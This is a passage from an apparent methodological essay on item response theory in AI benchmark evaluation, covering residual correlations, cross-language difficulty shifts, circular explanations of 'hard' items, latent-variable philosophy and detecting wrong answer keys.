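| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the two models' results were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 of the items. Both were right on only 0.30, so the covariance is −0.05. A single difficulty that lowers both models' chances of being right could produce a negative covariance only through sampling error. This is true however the evaluator defines difficulty, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate it first.

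With 100 items, two unrelated models would show a shortfall at least this large by chance about 2% of the time. An evaluator who compares 100 models has 4,950 pairs to check, so around a hundred pairs would look like refutations even if all the models were unrelated. One such pair proves little unless the evaluator chose it in advance or can repeat the result on new items.

The way a test was built can also create a negative correlation. Test builders sometimes remove items that models solve, to keep a test challenging. In the earlier two-model example, removing every item that both models solved leaves 55 of every 100. Each model is right on 15 of those 55, so if their results were independent we would expect both to be right on about four, but they are both right on none. Difficulty was the only link between the models' results in the full test. Using their answers to choose the items added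 another, so their results are no longer independent given difficulty. Collecting fresh answers to the remaining items would remove the added link.

If neither luck nor selection explains the negative correlation, an evaluator could still propose two kinds of difficulty. The two would have to trade off, so that questions with hard arithmetic, say, tend to have easy reading. If they were independent and both hurt every solver, they still couldn't produce a negative correlation. Such a trade-off may exist, but then the type of question explains the results.

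### Correlation left over between solvers

Most real models' results are positively correlated, so evaluators usually ask whether difficulty explains all of the correlation. They estimate each model's chance of success on each item, subtract it from the actual result, and correlate these differences, called residuals, between models. If two models' residuals are strongly correlated, the models have something in common that the fitted difficulty doesn't account for.

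A residual correlation near zero is much harder to interpret, because the fitting procedure removes correlation. For example, a Rasch model of two equally able solvers can fit a separate difficulty to each item. If both solvers get an item right, the fitted chance of a correct answer is 1 for each, and if both get it wrong, it is 0, so the residuals are zero either way. If only one is right, the fitted chance is 0.5 for each, and the residuals are +0.5 and −0.5. As long as each solver is right at least once when the other is wrong, the residual correlation is exactly −1, even if one copied most of its answers from the other.

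The effect weakens as the number of solvers grows, but it doesn't disappear. A Rasch fit by maximum likelihood matches the number of right answers on each item, so the residuals on each item add up to zero. The average correlation between pairs of solvers must then be negative, at about −1/(m − 1) for m solvers with similar spreads, or −0.03 for 35 solvers. An average close to zero is therefore no evidence of independence. Which pairs stand out is more informative, but even a high correlation for one pair could come from a poor fit, since Jo and colleagues note that residuals may also correlate when the fitted curve has the wrong shape for some items. In their experiments, the estimates also depended on which other models were in the table.

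An evaluator can avoid using fitted chances by comparing two solvers only on items with the same total number of right answers. If only difficulty links the solvers, their covariance within such a group tends to be negative, because the total is fixed and a right answer from one leaves fewer for the other. A clearly positive covariance therefore suggests a further link. The negative covariance is guaranteed for the Rasch model but not for every model with one dimension of difficulty, so Junker simulated the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models to check it. Out of 4,175 pairs for each model, the test flagged nine, two and four respectively. It would have flagged about 400 if the true covariances had been zero. False alarms are therefore rare, but the negative covariance that difficulty produces could also hide a weak further link.

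### Whether harder items lower every solver's chances

If difficulty never helps a solver and there is only one kind of difficulty, each solver's success rate should rise or stay level from the items that few other solvers got right to the items that most others got right. Junker calls this manifest monotonicity, and anyone can check it in the table. If a solver does clearly better on the items that most others got wrong, one shared difficulty can't explain its results.

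The count of right answers has to leave out the solver under test. Suppose three solvers nearly always fail the hard half of a test. On the easy half, two of them are nearly always right and the third is right half of the time. Of the items that exactly one solver gets right, the third solver gets about a quarter right. Of the items that exactly two solvers get right, it gets almost none right, because those two are nearly always the stronger solvers. Its success rate therefore seems to fall as items get easier, although its actual chance of success never falls. The apparent fall disappears when the count leaves out the third solver's answers. This is a version of an example that Junker reports.

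### One kind of difficulty or several

Results can pass these checks even when there is more than one kind of difficulty. *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2023) proves that a broad class of statistical models with several independent hidden dimensions also implies non-negative correlations and manifest monotonicity. Its example is a test of ten items, five of which depend on one ability and five on another, unrelated ability. With AI models in place of the items and questions in place of the test-takers, the equivalent could be ten models, five of which struggle with heavy arithmetic and five with long passages of text. An evaluator who checked only the correlations and the sorted success rates would have no reason to reject a single difficulty.

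Holland and Rosenbaum's stronger condition can distinguish the two cases. We can check it by comparing one model from each group of five, using only questions solved by the same number of the other eight models. Among these questions, those with easier arithmetic tend to have harder reading, since otherwise more of the other eight would have solved them. The two models' results on these questions therefore tend to be negatively correlated, which a single difficulty can't produce.

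Testing every consequence of the condition is impractical because there are too many possible groupings and most combinations of answers never occur. Ellis and Sijtsma instead test one covariance for each pair of columns. They use linear regression to predict each of the two from all the remaining columns, add the predictions to get a weighted sum, and group the rows by this sum (into tenths, for example). In their simulations, the false alarm rate stayed under control. With large samples, the weighted sum detected extra dimensions better than a plain count if one dimension mattered more than the other or if there was a third. With small samples and two equally important dimensions, the plain count did better.

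A successful test of this kind shows that one difficulty isn't enough to explain the results, but it doesn't identify the others. A test may also fail to detect other difficulties that exist, because it had too few items or because all the solvers had the same weaknesses.

### Whether the difficulty is the same for different groups of solvers

If difficulty depends only on the question for a given class of solvers, it shouldn't matter which members of the class an evaluator uses to estimate it. Test builders check this by looking for differential item functioning, where solvers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting an item right. A difference in pass rates alone doesn't show this, since one group may be more able.

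The usual check is the Mantel-Haenszel method. The evaluator sorts solvers into levels by total score and compares the groups within each level. At level k, let A and B be the numbers of solvers in group 1 who got the item right and wrong, C and D the same numbers for group 2, and T the total. The combined odds ratio is

α = Σ (A_k D_k / T_k) / Σ (B_k C_k / T_k)

A value of 1 means that the item is equally hard for matched solvers from both groups. Here are invented results for one item and two groups of 40 models:

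| Total score | Group 1, right / wrong | Group 2, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 / 18 | 2 / 8 |
| High | 8 / 2 | 18 / 12 |
| All | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |

The overall pass rates are identical, but group 2 has more high scorers and should have done better if the item were equally hard for both groups. Among low scorers, 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 answered correctly, and among high scorers, 80% and 60% did. The formula gives α = 4.8 / 1.8 = 2.67, so on the Rasch scale the item is harder for group 2 by the natural logarithm of 2.67, or about one logit.

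A result like this counts against the item having the same difficulty for both groups, but it doesn't explain the gap. The models in group 1 might have seen the question in training, or its wording might suit them. The method also can't detect a change that affects every item equally. If the whole test were one logit harder for group 2, that group's models would get lower total scores, and the evaluator would match them with weaker models from group 1. In the Rasch formula, adding one logit to every difficulty has the same effect as subtracting one from every ability. So an item can be called "harder for this group" only relative to other items that the evaluator assumes are equally hard for both.

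In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard used this approach to test whether questions keep their difficulty when translated. They gave 250 school maths problems in 11 languages to 102 language models, and 400 academic multiple-choice questions in seven languages to 103 models. The groups compared are the same models working in different languages. The researchers fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately for each language and, for the academic questions, each subject area.

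Difficulty partly carried over between languages. With the one-parameter model, the rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50 for the maths problems and 0.52 for the academic questions. On the maths problems, the correlation was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Within a language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences between languages.

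Dhar and colleagues then compared the difficulty of individual items in each language with their difficulty in English. To correct for a language being harder overall, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as fixed points. On average, 48.3% of the remaining maths problems and 31.8% of the remaining academic questions had shifted significantly. The average shifts were large, at 1.14 logits for the maths problems and 1.50 for the academic questions. Across both tests, they amount to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer at the item's own difficulty level.

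These percentages leave out the most stable quarter of the items. Counting that quarter as unchanged lowers them to about 36% and 24%. They are still far too high to treat an item's difficulty as independent of its language, even for the maths problems, where the calculations are the same in every language. The study doesn't separate bad translations from gaps in what the models had learned in each language. All its models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger models may show smaller shifts.

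### Predicting results outside the fit

A difficulty variable that only labels the pattern of results in a table can't predict how a model outside the table will do, because the label contains no information about that model. The most direct way to guard against an artificial difficulty is therefore to predict a new model's results. The evaluator estimates item difficulties from some models, gives a new model a few of the items to estimate its ability, and predicts its results on the rest.

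Such predictions can work very well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the method to answers from 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety tests, and predicted models' performance from only 1–3% of the questions. Random answers could not be predicted this way, so the results must contain a strong regularity. But a good prediction supports a fitted difficulty only if it is more accurate than the predictions of a simpler method.

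Dhar and colleagues made such a comparison. They fitted the one-parameter model to 80% of the language models and used the estimates to select the most informative half of the items. For the maths problems, the other language models' ranking on this half had a median correlation of 0.972 with their ranking on the full test, compared with about 0.96 for random selections of items. Both figures are inflated because each selected half is part of the full test. When they selected items in one language and ranked models in another, the correlations were 0.949 for maths and 0.877 for the academic questions. Selecting items by average accuracy gave 0.954 and 0.879. Similar results are expected, since the one-parameter model and the pass rates put the items in the same order. The success of the fitted difficulties in this study is therefore no evidence for anything beyond the pass rates.

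Held-out results can also help an evaluator choose between versions of a statistical model. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared four ways of fitting item response theory to language models by how well they predicted responses that the fit had not used. Scoring answers as right or wrong gave better predictions than using the probability that a language model assigned to each option. But all four versions assume a hidden difficulty, so the comparison could not have provided evidence against that assumption.

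Predicting results on new questions is a harder test, because the difficulty has to come from outside the results it is supposed to explain. A fit gives no difficulty for a question that was not in its data, so the evaluator has to get one from the question's content or from another group of solvers.

### Reliable estimates of something that may not exist

All of these tests depend on estimates, which may be poor even when a hidden difficulty is real. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues studied this problem with simulations in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (July 2026). Tests of AI models usually involve fewer solvers and many more items than tests of people, and the solvers' abilities may be lopsided or clustered, while the usual methods expect a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues generated artificial answers under three item response models, using realistic item properties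 and ability distributions from six widely used tests.

They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions: two classical statistical methods (marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo), a faster approximation called variational inference, and a neural network of the type that *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposed for AI tests. The classical methods could become infeasible on large tests. The methods that scaled up could give unreliable estimates of item properties and rankings when few models were tested or their abilities weren't normally distributed. All the simulated data came from an item response model with real difficulties, so these errors came from estimation alone. With real answers, the item response model itself may also be wrong.

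The opposite mistake is to treat reliable estimates as proof that difficulty exists. Estimates are reliable if repeating the measurement, for example with a different half of the solvers, gives nearly the same values. Adding a person's shoe size to their house number also gives the same result every time, but the total doesn't measure any property of the person. Reliability shows that the estimates aren't mostly noise, but it doesn't show what they measure.

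A reliable hidden variable may be something already familiar. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a large public leaderboard of language models. Standard methods extracted a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for the models' size, though researchers might easily take it for general ability. When Kearns included size explicitly, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted better on measures that penalise complexity. An item's fitted difficulty could similarly stand in for how often its subject comes up in training text.

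Different models can also fit the same answers equally well but give different estimates of the quantity they are supposed to measure. *Rasch still does not fit* cites an example from Goldstein's 1980 work. Another model with one hidden dimension fitted a set of test answers as well as the Rasch model did, but gave very different estimates of individual ability.

There may even be no hidden property at all. Truong and Koyejo discuss network models as an alternative to item response theory. In a network model, the observed results can influence one another directly. Suppose m solvers tend to pull each other towards the same result, perhaps because they learned from each other's answers. Let xⱼ be 1 if solver j is right and 0 if it is wrong, let s be the number who are right, and let the probability of a combination of results be proportional to

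exp(c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m + s²/2)

The term s²/2 makes agreement more likely, and nothing in the formula differs from one item to the next. But exp(s²/2) is also the average of exp(sz) when z follows a standard normal distribution. Substituting this average turns the formula into a mixture over z, and for any fixed z the solvers are independent, with

P(solver j is right) = exp(cⱼ + z) / (1 + exp(cⱼ + z))

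This is the Rasch formula, with cⱼ as the solver's ability and −z as the item's difficulty. The network and the hidden difficulty give every combination of right and wrong answers exactly the same probability, so even an unlimited number of items couldn't show which one produced the table. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to change something, for example by retraining one solver without the others' answers and checking whether its results still correlate with theirs.

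## When is "the question is hard" a circular explanation?

Suppose that 30 of 35 models fail an item, and an evaluator calls the item hard because so many failed. When someone asks why they failed, the evaluator answers that the item is hard. If "hard" only means that most models failed, this answer restates the result without explaining it.

Fitting a Rasch model first doesn't help, since on a complete table its difficulties only put the same counts on a different scale.

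### Three different faults

People call several kinds of bad explanation circular, and each needs a different fix. In the example above, the definition restates the result. A hard item can reasonably be defined as one that most of these models failed, and the label can be useful, but it can't explain why they failed. More data from the same models won't change that, because the explanation could not have been false.

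In other cases the explanation could be false, but the evaluator tests it with a statistic computed from the same results it is meant to explain. Suppose six solvers answer every item by tossing a coin, so no item is harder than any other. The evaluator labels an item hard if at most one solver got it right, which happens on average for 7 items in 64. The solvers' average accuracy on the items labeled hard is 14%, but if they tossed their coins again on the same items, they would average 50%.

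Correlations have the same problem. If m solvers are equally accurate and their results are unrelated, each solver's results still have a correlation of 1/√m with the number of solvers who were right, because that number includes the solver's own result. The correlation is 0.41 for six solvers and 0.17 for 35. If the solver is left out of the count, the expected correlation is zero.

An explanation can also be true and not circular, but explain very little. The standard example comes from Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep. This answer has some content because it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the patient's expectations or the late hour, and a trial with dummy pills could prove it wrong. But it doesn't explain how opium works.

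"The models failed because the item is hard" can be read in the same way, to mean that something about the item makes failure likely. This claim rules out a run of bad luck or a crash in the testing software, and repeated attempts could refute it, but it doesn't identify what about the item makes failure likely.

### Rewards, rats and a Martian

Psychologists had this dispute about rewards in the 1940s. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, animals come to repeat behaviour that has satisfying consequences. Later psychologists called such a consequence a reinforcer, and many defined a reinforcer as any stimulus that strengthens the behaviour it follows. Critics objected that, under this definition, "the rat learned because we reinforced it" means only "the rat learned because it learned".

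Paul Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) answers the charge of circularity by imagining a Martian who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze until it nearly always turns right. Turning right twists the rat's body, takes it closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and brings it to a box of knotty wood and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these things and finds that only the seeds affect whether the rat learns to turn right. He then finds that the seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling.

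Meehl therefore defines a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one response the animal can learn. He then adds a claim that the definition doesn't guarantee, the Weak Law of Effect, that every reinforcer works on all the animal's learnable responses. A stimulus that strengthened right turns but not lever-pressing, in rats known to be able to learn lever-pressing, would count against the law. Experimenters have to establish separately that the animal can learn the response. Otherwise a defender of the law could dismiss any failure by saying that the animal couldn't learn the response. Meehl does allow for exceptions. An experimenter probably can't use food to train a very hungry cat to carry a piece of liver across a room and leave it in a box, but can point to a competing response that gets in the way.

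He also describes a Strong Law, that every learned increase in a response involves such a reinforcer. This law could also be false, though he admits that it would be hard to refute unless it specified amounts or times.

For test items, the counterpart of the Weak Law is that items which one group of solvers usually fails will also be hard for other solvers of the same kind. Qwen3 models did worse on questions that other language models had found hard, which supports this claim. In contrast, difficulty ratings for Putnam problems held for human contestants but not for six language models. The phrase "of the same kind" needs the same care as "learnable". If an evaluator excludes every model that finds a supposedly hard item easy, on the grounds that it must have seen the answer, the claim becomes impossible to refute. The counterpart of the Strong Law, that models fail only because of difficulty,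 is false whenever an answer key is wrong.

An explanation doesn't have to succeed in new settings to avoid being circular. Even if seeds had worked only in the maze, the Martian would have learned something by removing them and seeing that no preference developed. But nobody can remove an item's difficulty and leave everything else about it unchanged, so evaluators rely more on new solvers than the Martian had to rely on new tasks.

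### Depth of processing and fitness

In 1972 the psychologists Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart proposed that people remember a word better if they process it deeply, by thinking about its meaning, than if they attend only to its look or sound. Critics such as Alan Baddeley complained that there was no separate measure of depth. When a task led to good memory, a researcher could infer that the processing had been deep and then cite the depth to explain the memory.

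Processing time was an obvious candidate for a separate measure of depth. But in 1975 Craik and Endel Tulving found that people took longer on a fiddly task about a word's pattern of vowels and consonants than on a question about its meaning, and still remembered the word less well. Either time didn't measure depth or depth didn't determine memory. Craik and Tulving could reasonably reject time as a measure of depth, because they had classed the vowel task as shallow for reasons unconnected with how well people remembered the words. If they had changed the classification after seeing the memory scores, their explanation would have been circular.

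Biologists have had similar trouble with "the fittest survive". If fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, then fitter organisms leave more by definition. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed in 1979 that fitness is instead a propensity to leave offspring, which comes from an organism's traits and its environment. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor may leave more offspring, but it wasn't fitter. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends this interpretation as a solution to the circularity and specifies that the propensity rests on heritable physical traits.

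An item's difficulty could likewise be its tendency to make a certain kind of solver fail under certain conditions. The failure rate is then evidence of difficulty, and it can mislead, as it did with the coin-tossers. This definition avoids merely restating the failure rate. But the general statement that harder items produce more failures is still not very informative, since a stronger tendency to cause failure will almost inevitably produce more failures over many attempts. The informative claims are about particular items and the features that give them this tendency.

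Even a correct propensity may not reveal the cause. *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is* points out that two traits that always occur together must have the same fitness, even if one promotes survival and the other is neutral or harmful. Similarly, if every question with a diagram is long and every long question has a diagram, the two groups have the same failure rate, even if only length causes the failures.

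### How to break the circle

One way to avoid the circularity is to measure difficulty without using the results it is supposed to explain. The measure can be based on the content of the questions or on results from a different group of solvers. It may turn out to be the wrong measure, as the case of processing time shows, but if that weren't possible, it wouldn't be independent of the results.

Another way to avoid circularity is to fix the difficulties in advance and see whether new solvers fail on the same items. This works even if the difficulties came from other models' results. It shows that the pattern extends beyond the original solvers, but not that difficulty is the reason, since new solvers would also be marked wrong on an item with a wrong answer key.

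The evaluator can also change the items. Suppose an evaluator thinks that problems with more steps are harder, and rewrites a set of three-step problems so that each needs six. If a model's accuracy falls, the extra steps probably caused it. To attribute the fall to difficulty, the evaluator also needs separate evidence that the new versions are harder, such as students' scores on both versions. Without that evidence, the experiment still shows how the extra steps affect accuracy, but calling the new versions "harder" adds nothing to the explanation. If students do worse on the six-step versions and the model doesn't, difficulty for students isn't what limits that model.

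### A difficulty scale from Korean students

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured difficulty without using models. It collected 664 mathematics problems from the 2014–2025 editions of South Korea's national university entrance exam. For 339 of them, it also had the percentage of students who answered incorrectly, from nationwide cohorts of hundreds of thousands. The country's public educational broadcaster gathers answers from a large share of test takers after each exam and publishes these rates through its educational platform. It publishes them only for problems worth three or four points, so many of the easier problems have no rate.

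Park and colleagues decided against item response theory partly because fitting it to the students would have required each student's answers, and only totals are public. Their more basic objection was that earlier work on AI had estimated difficulty from the responses of the systems being evaluated. Such estimates depend on which models took part and exist only after the test, whereas the students' error rates existed before any model attempted the problems.

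The models worked under two conditions, one in which they had to give only an answer and one in which they could reason at length first. (For some model families, the second condition used a separately trained version.) The researchers then calculated each problem's average accuracy across models and tested how well the students' error rate predicted it. R², the share of the variation between problems that a predictor accounts for, was 0.27 for direct answers and 0.18 with reasoning. For the number of points a problem was worth, which was the examiners' own indication of difficulty, R² was only 0.15 and 0.05.

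These values are modest, but the calculation could have produced zero, so they are evidence that students and models have trouble with some of the same features of problems. The remaining 73% and 82% of the variation is unexplained, so "it is hard for students" is at best a partial explanation of why models do badly on a problem.

Part of the scale may also reflect the exam's format. Of the 339 problems, 203 were originally multiple-choice, and a guess among five options succeeds a fifth of the time. Only nine of these 203 are among the 78 problems that more than three-quarters of students got wrong. The models had to answer every problem without options. But format can't fully explain the decline in accuracy, because the same decline appears among the 136 problems that never had options. When models answered these directly, accuracy fell from 50% on the problems that were easy for students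 to 40% on the medium ones and 26% on the hard ones. When they reasoned, it fell from 85% to 78% and 59%.

Two measures taken from the models' own outputs predicted accuracy much better. Output length had an R² of 0.50 for direct answers and 0.56 with reasoning. Disagreement among models, meaning the spread of their results on a problem, had an R² of 0.79 and 0.77. (These values aren't directly comparable with 0.27 and 0.18, because this analysis combined the models' results differently.) Park and colleagues call the disagreement measure "structurally circular", and the arithmetic supports this. If a share p of the models solve a problem, the variance of their results is p(1 − p), so a variance of 0.16 means that p is either 0.2 or 0.8. If most problems on a test are solved by fewer than half the models, or most by more than half, the amount of disagreement therefore nearly determines the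 accuracy. Here, average accuracy was below one half at all three levels of difficulty when models answered directly, and above one half at all three when they reasoned.

R² fell to between 0.47 and 0.60 when the researchers took disagreement from one condition and accuracy from the other. This removes the direct arithmetical link between the two measures, so the remaining relationship is real. But both conditions used largely the same families of models, so any weakness those families share would appear in both sets of results.

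Park and colleagues conclude that a scale based on what models disagree about can't serve as the reference, because it would leave no way to ask whether a model fails where people fail. That is right for their question, but difficulty estimated from models' results isn't always circular. The results of 20 models can help explain those of a twenty-first, as long as the estimate leaves the twenty-first out. The explanation would then be that this model fails on the same items as the others, which could be false.

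They also tested whether the students' error rate adds anything to more ordinary facts about a problem. The error rate, points, exam track or subject, text length and presence of a figure together gave an R² of 0.44 for direct answers and 0.42 with reasoning. Removing the error rate lowered these values by 0.08 and 0.11, more than removing any other predictor. The models' output with reasoning was also about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer for each additional percentage point of student error.

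The students' scale can show differences between models with similar accuracy. Park and colleagues measured the share of easy problems and the share of hard problems on which each model did worse than the students. Their "difficulty-aligned reasoning gain" is how much reasoning reduces the share for hard problems minus how much it reduces the share for easy ones. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had almost the same accuracy, 94.1% and 93.2%, but their gains were −4 and +18 percentage points. Reasoning therefore helped GPT-5.1 catch up with the students mainly on hard problems, while it helped GPT-5 slightly more on easy ones.

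A problem's difficulty for students can't explain some model failures. Among the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B usually solved 11 when answering directly but usually failed them in its reasoning version. Their difficulty for students is the same in both cases, so it can't account for the change. In the strongest models, there is also little for student difficulty to explain. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate rose by only 0.01 percentage points for each percentage point of student error, because the model made almost no mistakes.

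### What kind of thing is a hidden difficulty?

Borsboom's chapter *Latent variables* (2009) opens with a warning from the psychologist B. F. Skinner that anyone who turns the adjective "able" into the noun "ability" is in trouble. Going from "hard" to "difficulty" is the same move, and psychologists have argued for decades about what such nouns refer to. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), distinguish three views. They write about people's traits, but the views carry over to items:

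| View | What difficulty is | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A property the item has whether or not anyone measures it | Why solvers fail some items more than others, if the property exists |
| Constructivism | A concept that evaluators have invented to organise results | How results fit together, but not what produces them |
| Operationalism | The number that a particular calculation gives | Nothing about the results that went into the calculation |

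The operationalist view has the advantage of assuming no hidden property, but Borsboom and colleagues object that it makes every test measure a different variable. For items, this means that a difficulty calculated from models A and B is a different property from one calculated from B and C. It would then make no sense to ask whether two groups of models give the same difficulty, or whether an estimate is wrong. A difficulty calculated this way also can't cause the results it summarises. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about personality scores that researchers compute from test answers, arguing that the answers determine the score as parts determine a total.

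It matters whether a property summarises what we measure or causes it. Socioeconomic status summarises income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves a person's status, but improved status doesn't bring about the pay rise. Psychologists suppose that dominance, by contrast, causes people to answer yes to questionnaire items about whether they try to control others. A failure rate is a summary, like socioeconomic status, while the difficulty in an item response model is supposed to be a cause, like dominance. An evaluator who calculates a failure rate and then explains the failures by difficulty in the second sense has substituted a supposed cause for a summary.

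Borsboom and colleagues argue that item response theory makes sense only on the realist view, since an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value. This is a convincing account of what people assume when they estimate a difficulty, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a good fit doesn't prove that a latent variable exists (as we saw, one can be fitted to any complete table), and that most latent variables can't be identified apart from the results they are supposed to cause, so that "circularity looms". Realism allows difficulty to be a cause, but the evaluator still has to avoid the circularity by one of the methods above.

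Constructivists can avoid this burden by requiring only that the concept fit the observations. But a statistical model with one latent variable and another with two may fit the same observations equally well. Whether a test contains one kind of difficulty or two would then be a matter of convenience. Borsboom and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with how people use these models, though they admit that it needn't trouble a constructivist.

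Even a real latent variable may not explain how someone reaches an answer. Borsboom and colleagues describe Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence appears nowhere in this account. It may explain why Einstein scores higher than someone else, but not how he arrived at 13. Two equally intelligent people can also miss the same question for different reasons, one because of poor memory for patterns and the other because of trouble imagining rotations. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that if "intelligence" is merely shorthand for whatever process leads to an answer, the explanation is "trivially true, but uninformative".

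Difficulty, likewise, may explain why models fail one item more often than another without explaining what went wrong when a particular model failed a particular item. But an item is easier to change than a person's intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues note that we can easily test a claim about what Einstein could reach if he were taller, by giving him platform shoes, whereas nobody knows how to make the corresponding change to his intelligence. An evaluator, by contrast, can rewrite an item and give both versions to the same model.

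Not everyone accepts that a latent variable can cause differences between individuals without acting inside any of them. Weinberger argued in 2015 that if it is a cause, it must act within the individual. Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. Others doubt latent variables altogether. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), which defends them, complains that a prominent personality psychologist had compared them to the Easter bunny in an article the year before.

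### Whether a good summary is explanation enough

There is a reasonable case for not worrying about circularity. With 35 models and 2,000 questions, a Rasch model replaces 70,000 results with 2,035 numbers. If these also predict how the next model will do, they capture a regularity that nobody could see in the raw table. Requiring a mechanism as well would rule out many explanations that people accept. Meehl's examples are that a door keeps closing because it has a spring attached, and that a patient has certain symptoms because of the tuberculosis bacillus. Both explanations are informative even though they leave out the intermediate steps. Questions may also be hard for so many different reasons that no single mechanism exists.

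But we can look for the spring without watching the door close, and we can remove it and see what happens. The same is true of the bacillus. A difficulty that exists only as a fitted number can't be looked for or removed in this way. Borsboom and colleagues also repeat an older objection that treating latent variables as mere tools doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. This becomes a practical problem when the solvers change. Someone who knew only that the Putnam ratings predicted human scores would have had no reason to expect them to fail for language models.

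A predictive summary is enough for an evaluator who wants to know what score to expect from a similar model on similar items. But a developer who wants to fix the failures needs to know what the failed items have in common, which a list of their difficulties doesn't show.

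## How is difficulty told apart from a confounder?

Items that most models fail sometimes share only a fault in the test. Even if a question is easy, a wrong answer key raises its estimated difficulty and makes the next model fail it, so the wrong key is a confounder in the strict sense.

A causal diagram helps, with an arrow from A to B whenever changing A would change B. Difficulty has an arrow to failure, but so do wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and limits on answer length. Difficulty can also be the confounder, as when it has arrows to both answer length and failure.

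### Faults and formats that look like difficulty

Five features of a test often make items look harder than they are. (A sixth, whether a model saw the item in training, makes items look easier.)

| What makes the item look hard | Check | Result that counts against difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Compare strong and weak solvers; have experts solve the item without seeing the key | Strong solvers score worse than weak ones; the experts reject the key |
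| Ambiguous wording | Collect experts' answers, then reword the item | Experts and strong solvers split between the same answers until the rewording |
| Number of answer options | Ask the question without options, or correct for guessing | The difference from other items disappears |
| Many small steps bundled together | Set each step separately, from a correct starting position | Solvers get nearly every step right |
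| Output limit | Count the cut-off answers and raise the limit | The failures disappear |

The number of answer options affects accuracy because solvers can guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of questions and guesses on the rest, choosing each option equally often. Its expected accuracy is 70% with two options per question, 55% with four and 46% with ten. If p is the accuracy and k the number of options, the correction (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k) gives 40% in all three cases. Real models don't guess evenly, and a tempting wrong option can pull accuracy below 1/k. Asking the question without options is therefore a better check when it can be answered that way.

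Bundled steps matter because small risks of error add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) describes this kind of decline on long puzzles with simple individual steps, and found that isolating the steps improved reliability more than only shortening the text the model worked from. Errors aren't always independent, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures on three tests of AI agents resembled "self-conditioning", where a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more.

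A hundred-step task is hard if we measure difficulty by the number of steps. But failing it doesn't show that any single step is hard, and a developer would fix a problem with length differently from a problem with a hard step.

### Wrong answer keys

Strong models should do better than weak ones on a hard item, even if they all do badly. A wrong answer key tends to reverse this, because better models give the true answer more often and are marked wrong for it. For example, two four-option items could each have a pass rate of 30%. On the first, the weakest third of models score 25%, the middle third 25% and the strongest third 40%. On the second, they score 45%, 30% and 15%, so its answer key is probably wrong.

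Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. They used a four-parameter model, which adds a floor c and a ceiling d to the two-parameter curve:

P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor allows for guessing. The ceiling is the chance that a solver of unlimited ability matches the answer key. A hard question with a correct key has a high difficulty parameter b and a ceiling near 1, while a wrong key lowers the ceiling.

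Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best, and three are multiple-choice tests of science or mathematics. They first estimated the models' abilities from items on which stronger models tended to do better, then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item separately. The fitted ceilings clustered at 0 and 1, which made them poor for ranking. So they fitted each item twice more, with the ceiling forced to 1 and then to 0, and ranked the items by how much better the fit was with the ceiling at 0.

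The method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them had either a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Leaving aside items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. In one, the response keyed as better claimed that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Other errors had carried over unchanged from older datasets into newer ones. Items without a single defensible answer, such as those with duplicate options, tended to rank as less suspicious, so the method separates ambiguity from difficulty less sharply than it separates wrong keys from difficulty.

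A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models gave an answer other than the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Most of the evidence therefore comes from strong models' answers differing from the key, and the fitted curves add a little.

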